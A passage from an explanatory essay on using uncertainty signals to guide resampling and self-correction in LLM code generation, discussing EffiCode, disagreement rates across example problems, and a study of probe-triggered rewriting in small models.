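Another response to uncertainty is to sample the same model again. In *On Sample-Efficient Code Generation*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced EffiCode, which estimates solvability to decide which problem gets the next sample. It favours problems where few of the samples so far have syntax errors and where the code resembles code for problems the model has already solved. It also stops generating a program as soon as it finds a syntax error that later lines can't fix.

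Tests of EffiCode used GPT-3.5 on problems that the model solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts. On 151 difficult contest problems, EffiCode needed 16% fewer samples to match the result of drawing 100 samples per problem. This is a modest reduction, and the method needs a record of graded solutions. It doesn't use disagreement in behaviour between sampled programs.

Disagreement would be a risky replacement. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries and makes the same mistake the other 99 times. Another 100 samples have a 63% chance of including a correct program, so they are worth drawing if there are tests to recognise it. But the problem's disagreement rate is only about 0.02, and nine times out of ten a batch of ten programs will show no disagreement. Problems G and H in the eight-problem example never produce a correct program, yet G's disagreement rate is 0.32 and H's is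 the highest of the eight. A system that spends samples where disagreement is high would choose both of them over the problem the model can sometimes solve.

The opposite policy is to give up on problems where the sampled programs disagree a lot. This means abandoning D and E, which the model can solve, and continuing to sample programs for F, where every program makes the same mistake.

Without tests, extra samples help even less often, because they make a majority vote more reliable only when the correct programs form the largest cluster, as on problem D. The largest cluster on problem E is wrong, so more samples make the vote more likely to pick a wrong program.

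### Rewriting uncertain programs

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tried to use uncertainty to trigger self-correction in three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Generating many samples for every problem is slow, so they trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity on a single program. If the predicted uncertainty was above a threshold, the model wrote another program, up to five times. The system returned the first program below the threshold, or the least uncertain one if none qualified.

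| Model | Change on HumanEval (31 problems) | Change on BigCodeBench (155 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3 problems | −5 problems |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −1 | −6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −1 | +9 |

Accuracy fell in five of six settings, and generation took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that weak uncertainty signals are harmful as triggers. I think "useless" is closer to what they found, because the net loss was seven problems out of 558 attempts, and two of the five drops were one problem each.

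Part of the reason is the weak signal. The probe's correlation with correctness on HumanEval was between −0.20 and −0.48. (The paper reports up to 0.84 for a measure it calls P(True), but that is the share of samples that pass the tests, so it already contains the answer.)

But a better signal might not have helped much, because the correction step is weak too. The original program came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and the replacements were random samples from the same model. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, a random replacement has a 10% chance of being right, even if the warning was correct. If the warning was false, the system may replace a working program with a broken one. To gain anything, the system has to choose well among programs for the same problem, and a score that separates hard problems from easy ones can't necessarily do that.

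Rakasi and colleagues also ran a version that kept rewriting until the program passed the benchmark's tests. It solved 70 more problems in total, with gains in all six settings. Users are assumed not to have those tests, so this result is an upper limit, not a rival method. It does show that the models could often write a correct program within a few attempts. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty scores, which take little compute, to decide when to run more demanding checks. This fits their results better than replacing those checks with the scores.
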